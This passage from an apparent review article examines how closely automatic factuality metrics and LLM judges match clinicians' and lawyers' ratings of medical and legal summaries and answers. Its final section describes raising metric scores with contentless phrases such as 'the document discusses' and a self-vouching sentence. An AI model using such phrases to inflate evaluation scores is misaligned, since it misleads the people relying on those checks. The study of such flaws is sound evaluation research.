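GPT-4 did clearly better than the older metrics on comparators and results, which a reader needs to tell whether a treatment worked. The version with extraction, which Joseph and colleagues single out as the best, has only a tiny lead. The two versions score 0.474 and 0.475 on Kendall's correlation, another measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items. Three small models also used as judges (Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters) reached at most 0.12. GPT-4's written reasons were usually logical, though it sometimes ignored critical errors and rated the summary too generously.

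The older metrics are weak partly because they measure something different from what the students rated. One trial compared general healthy eating advice with several kinds of personalised advice, including some based on a gene linked to heart health. GPT-4's summary described only the gene test and never mentioned the general advice. AlignScore could pass every sentence of this summary, because it checks only whether the source supports what the summary includes. The students would mark the general advice as a missing comparator.

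Some of these summaries added explanations that the abstract lacks, as did the human-written cancer summaries that Stenzl and colleagues tested. Llama-2, for example, correctly explained "third molars" as wisdom teeth. But 31% of GPT-4's summaries and 38% of Llama-2's contained at least one addition that was not factual. Joseph and colleagues did not test the metrics on these additions because checking them takes outside knowledge.

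They do report that the metrics agree with experts about whole systems. The students' average ratings were 3.53 for Alpaca, 3.33 for GPT-4 and 3.00 for Llama-2, and QAFactEval, QuestEval and AlignScore all ranked them in the same order. But a random ordering would match the students' one time in six, and QuestEval separated GPT-4 from Llama-2 by only 0.003. Alpaca's first place may again reflect copying. It simplified mainly by deleting text, and its ROUGE-L overlap with the abstracts was 0.48, compared with about 0.14 for the other two.

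### When the averages match

*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) reports much closer agreement, but it compares averages. It covers four medical tasks: summarising papers, summarising them for lay readers, answering questions from supplied passages, and answering the same questions without the passages. An NLI model and an LLM (GPT-4o mini, in an adapted FActScore) each checked the atomic claims in every output against the source document, then checked the claims that failed against Wikipedia. A third score, unanimous voting, accepts a claim only if both checkers do.

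Eight employees with a medical background scored 20 outputs per task for factual correctness from 1 to 100. Two people read each output.

| Task | Ordinary FActScore | LLM | NLI | Unanimous | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Lay summaries | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
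| Answers without passages | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that unanimous voting correlates best with expert judgment on the first three tasks. For both kinds of summary, its average score is less than a point from the annotators' average, but scores can have close averages without being correlated. If annotators gave four summaries 100, 90, 80 and 70, and a metric gave them 70, 80, 90 and 100, both averages would be 85 but the correlation would be −1. A program that gave every paper summary 84 without reading it would match the annotators' average exactly. With only 20 texts per task, the averages could also be close by chance.

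The results depended on the task, as question answering shows. When the model was given passages, the LLM checker accepted every claim, so the unanimous score equals the NLI score. Without passages, the unanimous score was less than half the annotators' average, and ordinary FActScore was closest to that average. The NLI model probably rejected many true claims because they appeared in neither the short reference text nor the retrieved Wikipedia passage.

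Some of the unanimous scores elsewhere in *FActBench* can't be right. A rule that requires both checkers to agree can never accept more claims than the stricter checker does. But among the scores that use only the source document, 16 of the 24 unanimous scores are higher than the lower of the two individual scores, and 14 of those 16 are within 0.1 of the mean of the two. For GPT-4o mini's paper summaries, for example, the LLM score is 95.8, the NLI score is 77.4 and the "unanimous" score is 86.6, which is their mean. Mixtral's unanimous score on the same task is higher than both of its individual scores. It looks as if someone averaged the checkers' votes instead of requiring them to agree. The document-only unanimous scores are therefore best ignored. The comparison with annotators is unaffected because it uses the scores that add Wikipedia, which don't have this problem.

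### Clinicians' summaries as the standard

Many clinical studies compare a model's summary with one that a clinician wrote. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had ten physicians compare GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patient questions and progress notes with human-written ones. The physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases, the human one in 19%, and neither in the remaining 45%. Their preferences correlated at only about 0.2 with the metrics. For correctness, the highest correlations were with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts, and MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts.

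The design of the study probably kept these correlations low. Physicians compared GPT-4's summary with a human-written one, and the metrics used that same human-written summary as their reference. If GPT-4 had copied it word for word, its summary would have received a perfect score, but the physicians would have had no preference. GPT-4's summary could be better than the human one only by differing from it, and any difference tends to lower the score.

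Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, avoided this by asking experts to score each summary by itself. Six open models each summarised 30 patient records for radiologists. Across the 180 summaries, reference-based metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore correlated at 0.44 to 0.57 with expert ratings of relevance, but only at 0.10 to 0.23 with whether a summary contained a hallucination. The rarity of hallucinations doesn't explain the lower correlations, because the experts' average scores imply that about 29% of the summaries contained one, and at that rate a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.78.

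Small LLM judges missed most of the summaries in which experts found hallucinations. The experts found them in nine of the 30 summaries by one model, Qwen3-32B, and two judges, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, each caught only two of the nine. In the wider set of summaries, LLM judging caught an invented history of alcohol abuse but missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C. Larger judges might have done better, but Vasilev and colleagues used only models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, because privacy rules restrict what it can send to outside companies.

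A clinician's summary can also contain information that no model could have found. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports a search of patients' earlier notes that found support for only 18.8% of 33,522 facts from physician-written discharge summaries. The rest may come from conversations with patients or decisions doctors made on the day of discharge. If a model's summary lacks one of these facts, a reference-based metric can't show whether the model overlooked it or never had access to it.

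The true share with support is probably higher than 18.8%, though. The same search found support for only about 65% of the facts in summaries by two LLMs, whose only information about the patient was the supplied notes. Either those models made up many facts or the search often missed evidence in the notes.

### Checking against the patient record

The alternative is to check a summary against the record itself. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that works in three steps:

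1. Split both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements.
2. For each statement in the summary, retrieve up to 50 related statements from the notes.
3. Ask Llama 3.1 70B whether the notes support the statement, fail to support it (because they contradict it or back only part of it) or don't address it.

In one summary, an LLM wrote that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this claim as not supported because nurses had noted that the intubation was for a procedure.

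Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from LLM-written and physician-written summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours. On the LLM-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

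Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact with a consensus, from which voting had removed many individual mistakes, but compared clinicians with other individuals, whose mistakes remained. This difference weakens their suggestion that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. Suppose each clinician is right 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they make mistakes independently. Two of them would then agree on only 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of statements. So we would expect an agreement of 84.7% from clinicians who are about as accurate on sentences as VeriFact. For atomic claims, the same rough calculation gives an accuracy of 94% for clinicians, higher than VeriFact's 88.8%.

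The high overall figures also depend heavily on statements that the record supports, which made up most of the LLM-written text. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement among the three fell to between 31% and 34%. When only two of three people choose the same label, one pair in three agrees, so figures near a third suggest that all three clinicians rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. VeriFact did worse on physician-written summaries, where many statements had no counterpart in the available notes. Its agreement with the consensus there was about 79%, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels.

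*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) examined the splitting step on 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. For discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini extracted 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. Clinical experts then reviewed the lists of facts for 20 notes. Every fact they checked from GPT-4o was correct, compared with 45% of those from Llama 3 8B, but only one list in 20 was complete. If a splitter gets more than half the facts wrong, as Llama 3 8B did here, the score depends as much on the splitter as on the summary.

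Munnangi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's entailment labels with the experts' on 1,036 pairs of texts. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs in which the experts found support, but the experts rejected 14% of all the pairs it accepted. It therefore accepted unsupported text more often than it rejected supported text, and the first error is more dangerous in a hospital.

Older metrics can do reasonably well on hospital records. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared a broad set of them with detailed annotations of summaries for patients with HIV. Metrics not trained on clinical text correlated well with the annotations but relied too much on whether summaries copied the source text, as they may have done in the study by Ramprasad and colleagues. Most metrics worked best when given one summary sentence at a time and only a small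 amount of relevant source text.

### Facts that clinicians choose in advance

The highest kappa in this area comes from a narrower task. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians picked three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, based on the original discharge summary. One fact was that a patient would return the next week to have a small skin cancer removed. A jury of ten LLMs then voted on whether a model-written summary included each fact.

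Seven physicians answered the same questions, and their majority vote served as the standard. On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with that majority was 81% (95% confidence interval, 66% to 92%). A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. The interval for the difference runs from −1 to 29 percentage points, so the jury was probably at least as good as one physician, but the study doesn't establish that it was better.

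On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, only 2 points higher than a single physician's. Grolleau and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the jury "non-inferior" if it was at most 10 points worse, and they report that it met this criterion with P < 0.001. But the interval for the difference runs from −11 to 15 points, so its lower end is past the 10-point limit. This interval corresponds to a P value of roughly 0.03 or 0.04, so the evidence from the second set is much weaker than reported.

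Checking a summary for one chosen fact is much easier than finding whatever errors it contains. Each judge receives one fact and one summary, and only has to decide whether the fact is there. To find errors, a program must split the summary into claims and search the patient's whole record for each one, and patients in this study had a median of 12 progress notes. Both steps can go wrong, as they did for FactEHR and VeriFact.

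The statistics are also more favourable. According to the jury, the GPT-4o summaries included 65% of the key facts, so "present" and "absent" were both common. With that split, a kappa of 81% means that the jury and the physicians agreed on about 91% of the facts. If only 5% of the facts had been absent, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 9%. Studies that look for rare hallucinations have a similarly uneven split.

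The physicians' votes validate only the jury's verdicts on whether a fact was present. The jury also checked for contradictions of the key facts and reported rates of 10% to 25% for different systems, but only a manual review by the researchers supports these rates. In one case, a summary said a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another drug. The jury would miss an invented allergy unless it conflicted with one of the three key facts.

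Facts chosen from a physician's discharge summary could again include information that the notes never contained. This may matter less here than elsewhere because Grolleau and colleagues classed 46 of the 90 facts as diagnoses and 36 as treatment changes, both of which doctors usually record during the stay. Only five were follow-up actions.

Setting the questions in advance doesn't guarantee high agreement. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), five LLMs answered 46 checklist questions about each of 50 discharge summaries. Their kappas with a clinician ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest and GPT-5.4 at 0.42. One clinician's answers are a noisier standard than the majority vote of seven, which probably explains some of the gap. A checklist meant for every patient may also leave more room for interpretation than a question about one patient's skin cancer.

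### Agreement on the errors themselves

The newest models can also appear to agree with clinicians almost perfectly when most of the sentences they label are supported. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label each sentence of a medical summary as supported or hallucinated, compared its labels with those of two clinicians on 46 documents, and reported an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.97. But GPT-5 labelled only about 4% to 7% of the sentences in these datasets as hallucinated. At that rate, a program that called every sentence supported would also score about 0.97.

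GPT-5 agreed less with the clinicians on which sentences were hallucinated. The two clinicians also agreed less with each other on this, so GPT-5 isn't the only cause. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) reports that physicians accept valid inferences in clinical notes generated from doctor-patient conversations, so a judge that flags everything not stated outright in the conversation greatly overestimates hallucination. A judge with access to medical knowledge and instructions to allow such inferences gave scores closer to the physicians' own.

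Bedi and colleagues also measured how many sentences a clinician would have to recheck, which is more useful to a hospital. They adjusted each metric's cut-off so that at most about 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. The table shows the share of summary sentences each metric flagged at that cut-off.

| Type of summary | GPT-5-mini | AlignScore | NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|
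| Doctor–patient conversations | 14% | 66% | 48% |
| Hospital stays | 14% | 59% | 61% |
| Radiology reports | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| Discharge summaries | 23% | 77% | 74% |
| Biomedical papers | 8% | 20% | 49% |

A clinician who used AlignScore on discharge summaries would have to recheck three-quarters of the text, which saves little time. The comparison may favor GPT-5-mini, because the labels came from GPT-5 and the two models could miss the same errors. But GPT-5-mini still flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had labeled as hallucinated (88%). That is far better than the two out of nine that Vasilev and colleagues' small judges caught, although Bedi and colleagues had set the cut-offs using most of the same documents.

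## Do the scores agree with experts on answers?

Experts who grade an answer often have no source document to check it against, so they must first decide what a good answer would contain. The best metrics still reach correlations of about 0.7 with clinicians' or lawyers' grades, but some of these results are based on very few errors, or on errors that researchers planted in the answers.

### Medical claims and a graph of medical knowledge

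Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a metric called FAITH that needs no reference answer. It looks for support in a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as labelled links between concepts. Their graph, the Unified Medical Language System, combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has over 23 million links among 3.4 million concepts. FAITH scores an answer in four steps:

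1. GPT-4o extracts claims that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough / is a symptom of / bronchiectasis".
2. The program matches the subject and object to concepts in the graph, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" count as the same thing. It drops any claim that it can't match.
3. It finds the shortest path of links between the two concepts.
4. It scores each path and averages the scores over all the claims.

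The score for one claim is

claim score = similarity / total cost of the links

Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the claim's relation and the relations along the path. The last link adds a penalty of 1/*u*, where *u* measures how closely that link's relation is associated with the claim's relation elsewhere in the graph. Each earlier link adds a penalty of e^(100 × PageRank)/*u*, where PageRank measures how central the next concept on the path is. Long paths and paths through very general concepts therefore give weak support.

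As an invented example, suppose the graph links dry cough directly to bronchiectasis, the similarity is 0.9 and *u* is 1 throughout. The claim scores 0.9. If the shortest path instead has two links with an average similarity of 0.8, and passes through a specialised concept with a PageRank of 0.001, the score is 0.8/(e^0.1 + 1) = 0.38. With a general concept that has a PageRank of 0.01, the score is 0.8/(e + 1) = 0.22. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests the claim contradicts the graph.

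Dropping unmatched claims seems risky. If a chatbot invents a drug, the name will match nothing in the graph, so the claim is dropped and the score doesn't change. Reducing a claim to two concepts and a relation may also lose a dose or a condition, such as the one about stomach ulcers in the ibuprofen answer. Phrase similarity can also be high for opposites such as "indication" and "contraindication", which are nearly the same word.

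FAITH nonetheless agreed fairly well with clinicians. Twenty UK clinicians each graded five answers to questions from a pool of 16. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' grades, compared with 0.08 for BLEU. The other baselines, including BERTScore and FActScore, also did worse than FAITH. The clinicians agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.64.

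The correlation is based on at most 48 answers, three for each of 16 questions. With 48 answers, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.82. The clinicians also rated the official answers highest and Llama's lowest, so part of a metric's correlation could come just from telling the three sources apart.

The baselines didn't include an LLM prompted to grade the whole answer, which is probably the most important one. The trial summaries in *FACTPICO* allow a rough comparison: FAITH's correlation with the experts there was 0.61, and Joseph and colleagues had already reported 0.62 for GPT-4 as a judge. The two papers may have calculated the correlation differently, but the figures give little reason to think that FAITH's graph agrees with experts better than a good LLM judge does.

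FAITH's advantage may be that it identifies particular claims. In each answer they graded below full marks for factuality, the clinicians marked the most incorrect claim. FAITH picked out these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 84% of these answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because five claims chosen at random from an answer with eight would include the marked one 63% of the time.

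### How often researchers check medical judges

Most researchers who automate the grading of medical text use an LLM judge instead of a graph. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that did so. Ninety of them used an OpenAI model as a judge. The review collects three measures of agreement with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
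|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical verdicts | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures come from at most 35 of the 134 studies (about a quarter), because at least one study appears in two rows. The share that compared a judge with people in any way is probably higher, because some studies reported accuracy or F1 instead. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish the result when their judge agreed poorly with doctors, which would make the medians too high.

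The medians also mix very different tasks. The highest kappa, 0.88, comes from a study in which GPT-4o rated the quality of medical images rather than factuality. The highest share of identical verdicts, 0.96, comes from multiple-choice questions based on guidelines. For free-form counselling answers, GPT-4o's correlation with experts was only 0.48. A developer who wants to know whether a judge can grade free-form answers to patients would learn more from a study of that task than from the median.

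How researchers define agreement matters just as much. One judge gave the same verdict as at least one expert in 83% of cases, but matched the majority of experts in only 51%. The first standard is very lenient because when two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches one of them. The judge therefore gets full credit on the questions where the right answer is least clear.

Good agreement on ordinary material may not carry over to faulty material. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78. When the researchers altered the concepts, its kappa fell to 0.24.

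### Scoring an answer the way a lawyer reviews it

For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) first asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers generally said they check each assertion in an answer against the contract, then look for omissions. One said they would do this by searching the contract for key words.

LeMAJ imitates this process. An LLM reads the contract, the question and the answer, splits the answer into units called Legal Data Points, and gives each one a tag. "Incorrect" means that the unit contains a factual error or hallucination. "Irrelevant" means that it is true but doesn't help to answer the question, and "correct" means that it is both true and relevant. The LLM then adds any important points that the answer left out and tags them "missing". Four formulas turn the tags into scores:

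- Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
- Recall = correct / (correct + missing)
- Relevance = the harmonic mean of precision and recall

In one example, the question is "What are the payment terms?" The answer says that the terms depend on the schedule in a separate statement of services, and that invoices are due within 45 days unless the order form specifies otherwise. The tags are:

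| Unit | Tag |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the statement of services. | Correct |
| The customer must pay invoices within 45 days of receiving them. | Correct |
| The order form may specify different terms. | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services for late payment, unless the parties are in dispute over it. | Missing |

Correctness is 2/2 = 1.00. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67. The "irrelevant" tag is debatable, because the order form is an exception to the 45-day rule, and a customer whose form lists 30 days would want to know that.

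Lawyers often disagree about relevance too. When two of them graded 150 answers on a five-point scale, they gave the same grade for correctness 77% of the time and for relevance 53% of the time. When they tagged LeMAJ's units instead, agreement rose to 88% on correctness but only to 54% on relevance. This disagreement limits how closely any metric can match their relevance grades.

The researchers tested LeMAJ on two datasets. The private one has roughly 1,000 questions and answers about nine kinds of contract, including leases and non-disclosure agreements. The public one has 150 questions about 12 contracts from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for LLMs. Because the model made so few mistakes on the public questions, the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers written by hand. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other answers and a later version judged them all.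 Using two versions of the same model may not prevent self-preference.

The table shows Pearson correlations with the lawyers' grades. DeepEval is a toolkit of ready-made LLM judges, and its row gives the better of two judges in each column. The BLEU row gives the best of four versions.

| Metric | Correctness, private | Correctness, public | Relevance, private | Relevance, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
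| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| DeepEval | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

LeMAJ did best in every column, even without the reference answers that BLEU and BERTScore had. But its authors work for Robin AI, which sells AI tools for reviewing contracts, and Amazon Web Services, which sells access to LLMs, so both companies benefit if automatic checks look reliable. Outsiders can't rerun the private half of the test. Three of LeMAJ's four correlations are also below 0.4, which is too low to rely on the score for a single answer.

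### When almost every answer is right

The exception, 0.70 for correctness on the public dataset, is probably high largely because of the 20 hand-written wrong answers. If the other 150 answers were all correct, a judge that caught only half of the 20 wrong ones and raised no false alarms would still have a correlation of 0.68 with the lawyers. On the private dataset, where the researchers did not add any wrong answers, LeMAJ's correlation was only 0.26.

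LeMAJ's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because more than 90% of the model's own answers were fully correct. LeMAJ's correctness score, rounded down to the nearest quarter, matched the lawyers' grade for 95% of the private answers and 88% of the public ones. But a program that gave every answer full marks would match the lawyers on more than 90% of the private answers and between 79% and 88% of the public ones, depending on how many of the original 150 were fully correct. LeMAJ may have done little better than this program on either dataset.

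The same problem is clearer in the counts of individual tags. The researchers compared several judges with lawyers on part of the private dataset. The last column shows how well each judge's tags matched the lawyers'.

| Who assigned the tags | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Missing | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 901 | 24 | 362 | 857 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 791 | 41 | 347 | 785 | 76% |
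| Haiku, a smaller model, after extra training | 988 | 0 | 343 | 714 | 82% |
| Jury of three trained models, majority vote | 978 | 1 | 446 | 793 | 85% |
| Jury trained and set up to catch errors | 858 | 20 | 444 | 924 | 84% |

The trained version of Haiku found no errors, yet it matched the lawyers better than Sonnet did. Only 24 of the 2,144 units were incorrect, so missing all of them lowers a judge's overall accuracy by about one percentage point. The majority-vote jury also scored slightly higher than the jury that flagged 20 units, though a law firm would presumably prefer the second. Anyone who picks a judge by overall accuracy on data like this may end up with one that never reports a false statement.

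Enguehard and colleagues propose using LeMAJ to decide which answers a lawyer can skip, and estimate that this would save up to 50% of review time on the private dataset and 30% on the public one. The 50% applies only to non-disclosure agreements; across all nine kinds of contract, LeMAJ cleared 31% of the answers. On the public dataset it cleared 51 of 150, which lawyers gave an average correctness of 0.96. The shortfall of 0.04 is equivalent to about two completely wrong answers that no lawyer would have read.

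One solution is to create more errors. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, started with answers that GPT-4 had written from retrieved legal documents. Legal professionals had checked that the documents supported these answers. The researchers then told GPT-4o to change the answers subtly. For example, one original answer says that the duty to preserve evidence ends when the case is resolved or the party no longer expects litigation. The altered version replaces the second condition with "the party files a motion to dismiss", which would be dangerous for a client to believe.

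The dataset contains 1,558 answers to 573 questions. The researchers tested text-similarity measures, NLI models and prompted LLMs on it, and the best method reached a macro-F1 of 0.8. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. If 95% of answers are supported, that judge has 95% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

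A score from a dataset with many planted errors doesn't show how a method would perform in daily use. Suppose a method catches 80% of unsupported answers and passes 80% of supported ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.8 when the two kinds are equally common. If only 50 of 1,000 real answers are unsupported, the method will flag 40 of them and 190 supported ones. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, and lawyers might soon stop reading them.

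The test also measures how well a method finds changes that GPT-4o made on request, which may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes by itself. The researchers work for Thomson Reuters and took their questions from Casetext, one of its legal research products, so this is another company testing methods on data from its own tool.

### Judges that mark legal writing

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested an LLM grader on exam papers full of errors, so rare errors can't explain its results. Three models took the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a made-up case. The official examining committee marked the drafts out of 100. GPT-4o then marked the same drafts, given the official criteria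 and the correct legal analysis.

Each cell below gives the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a small Polish model), in that order.

| Part of the mark | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Logic | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
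| Language and style | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so the committee failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o's scores would have passed them all comfortably. The two sets of scores differ most on legal provisions. For this criterion, GPT-4o was instructed to assess whether the draft relied on laws that exist and apply to the case. The committee found that Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist, and that GPT-4.1's draft relied on irrelevant rulings and invented a legal problem. GPT-4o still gave Claude's draft 28 out of 30, although a search of the statute would have shown that the articles don't exist.

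The Pearson correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, although GPT-4o's marks were 63 points too high on average. With only three drafts, this correlation is no evidence that GPT-4o ranks drafts well. But it shows how a study that reports only a correlation could recommend a judge that passes every failing paper, because correlation doesn't measure leniency.

The experiment can't fully support the paper's title because it tested only one judge from 2024, with one prompt, on three drafts. A stricter prompt might have helped. Li and colleagues describe a judge for medical training that marked leniently until its users told it to be harsher. The committee's reaction suggests that judges might be lenient with this sort of text because its flaws are easy to miss. The drafts looked legally valid to the examiners at first, and they saw the flaws only on closer reading.

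*AppellateGen*, a test based on Chinese appeals, provides a larger comparison. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, gave models a first-instance judgment and any new evidence, and asked them to write the appeal court's judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the results from 0 to 5 on four qualities. Four legal experts also reviewed 50 cases, and the Spearman correlations between the judge's scores and theirs were:

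| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Verdict matches the real one | 0.770 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.710 |
| Use of the law | 0.630 |
| Consistency with the facts | 0.453 |

The judge therefore agreed least with experts on the quality closest to faithfulness. The paper calls all four correlations strong, which overstates the correlation of 0.453. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.65.

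The high correlation for verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because the judge had the real outcome to compare with and had to give zero to any draft that decided the appeal the wrong way. It couldn't score the facts this way. The scoring guide for facts also puts two faults on one scale, giving 0 or 1 to a draft that makes up facts and 2 or 3 to one that overlooks the new evidence. If a draft uses the new evidence correctly but invents a minor detail, the guide doesn't make clear whether it deserves a 1 or a 4, so an expert and a judge could both notice the invention and still give very different scores.

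## Experiments that change the wording but not the facts

A study that compares a metric with experts needs expert labels, and we learn little from it when errors are rare or the experts disagree. Some researchers avoid both problems by editing a text and scoring it before and after. Because they know what they changed, they know that a sound metric's score should stay the same if the edit leaves the facts alone and rise if it corrects an error.

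The invented summary with the tenfold overdose says that Dr Shah started metoprolol 250 mg twice daily. Changing "started" to "prescribed" should leave the sentence's low score unchanged, while changing 250 mg to 25 mg should raise it. A metric has to pass both tests, because a program that gave every text 0.8 would pass the first without detecting any errors. An early study of this kind, *GO FIGURE* (2020), deliberately put errors into summaries. Metrics that responded the wrong way, for example by scoring the less factual summaries higher, also went wrong on model-written summaries, so edited texts seem to be a reasonable guide to real ones.

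The weak point of this design is the rewording. An LLM wrote it in most of these studies, and someone has to make sure that it keeps the facts the same.

### Easy cases, hard cases and corrections

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024; revised 2025) tested six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge that rated each summary's consistency with its source.

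Their first experiment used unedited summaries. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, how many of its words are new, and how much shorter it is. They then classed other summaries as "easy" if the network labelled them correctly with high confidence, "hard" if it was confidently wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

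All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. The performance of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply. The other four declined less on medium cases but still did poorly on hard ones. Ramprasad and Wallace suspect that the metrics rely on the same superficial cues as the network.

That is probably part of the explanation, but mistakes in the human labels would produce a similar drop. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the network judges 80% of texts correctly. About 17% of the texts it seems to get wrong would then be mislabelled, compared with only about 1% of those it seems to get right. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, point out that Honovich and colleagues reread 80 examples that their three best metrics had all misclassified and found labelling errors in 35.

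The second experiment's results are harder to dismiss. It paired each summary that contained an error with a version that a person had corrected using the smallest possible edit. An OpenAI model also rewrote each faulty summary in ways meant to keep the facts unchanged: it paraphrased, simplified or shortened the text, swapped in synonyms, reduced the vocabulary, reordered sentences, rephrased statements with negatives, or added an irrelevant sentence from the source. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked these rewrites.

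QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores did not rise meaningfully after a correction. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave a summary a lower score for negative phrasing, such as when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize" followed by a second "not". GPT-4o-mini performed best: its scores were consistently higher for the corrected summaries and changed little after the other edits, although negatives affected them somewhat too.

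Scores from all the metrics except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini also rose when the irrelevant source sentence was added, often by as much as they rose for a real correction. Much of this is arithmetic, because adding a supported sentence raises the share of sentences that are supported. If someone copied the sentence about losartan from Mrs Lee's note into the faulty summary, and that sentence scored 0.99, the SummaC-ZS score would rise from 0.66 to 0.74. The metric would be working as designed, but the summary would still contain the overdose, and the lowest sentence score would stay at 0.06.

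### Raising a score with empty sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that has no factual content. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries, found "the document" and "document discusses" among them, and combined these two into "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence to vouch for the summary: "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

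On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases by themselves scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. The gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed.

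The paper prints some examples, chosen because they are striking. The last column below is a calculation from the first two scores.

| Metric | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase | Mean of claim and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

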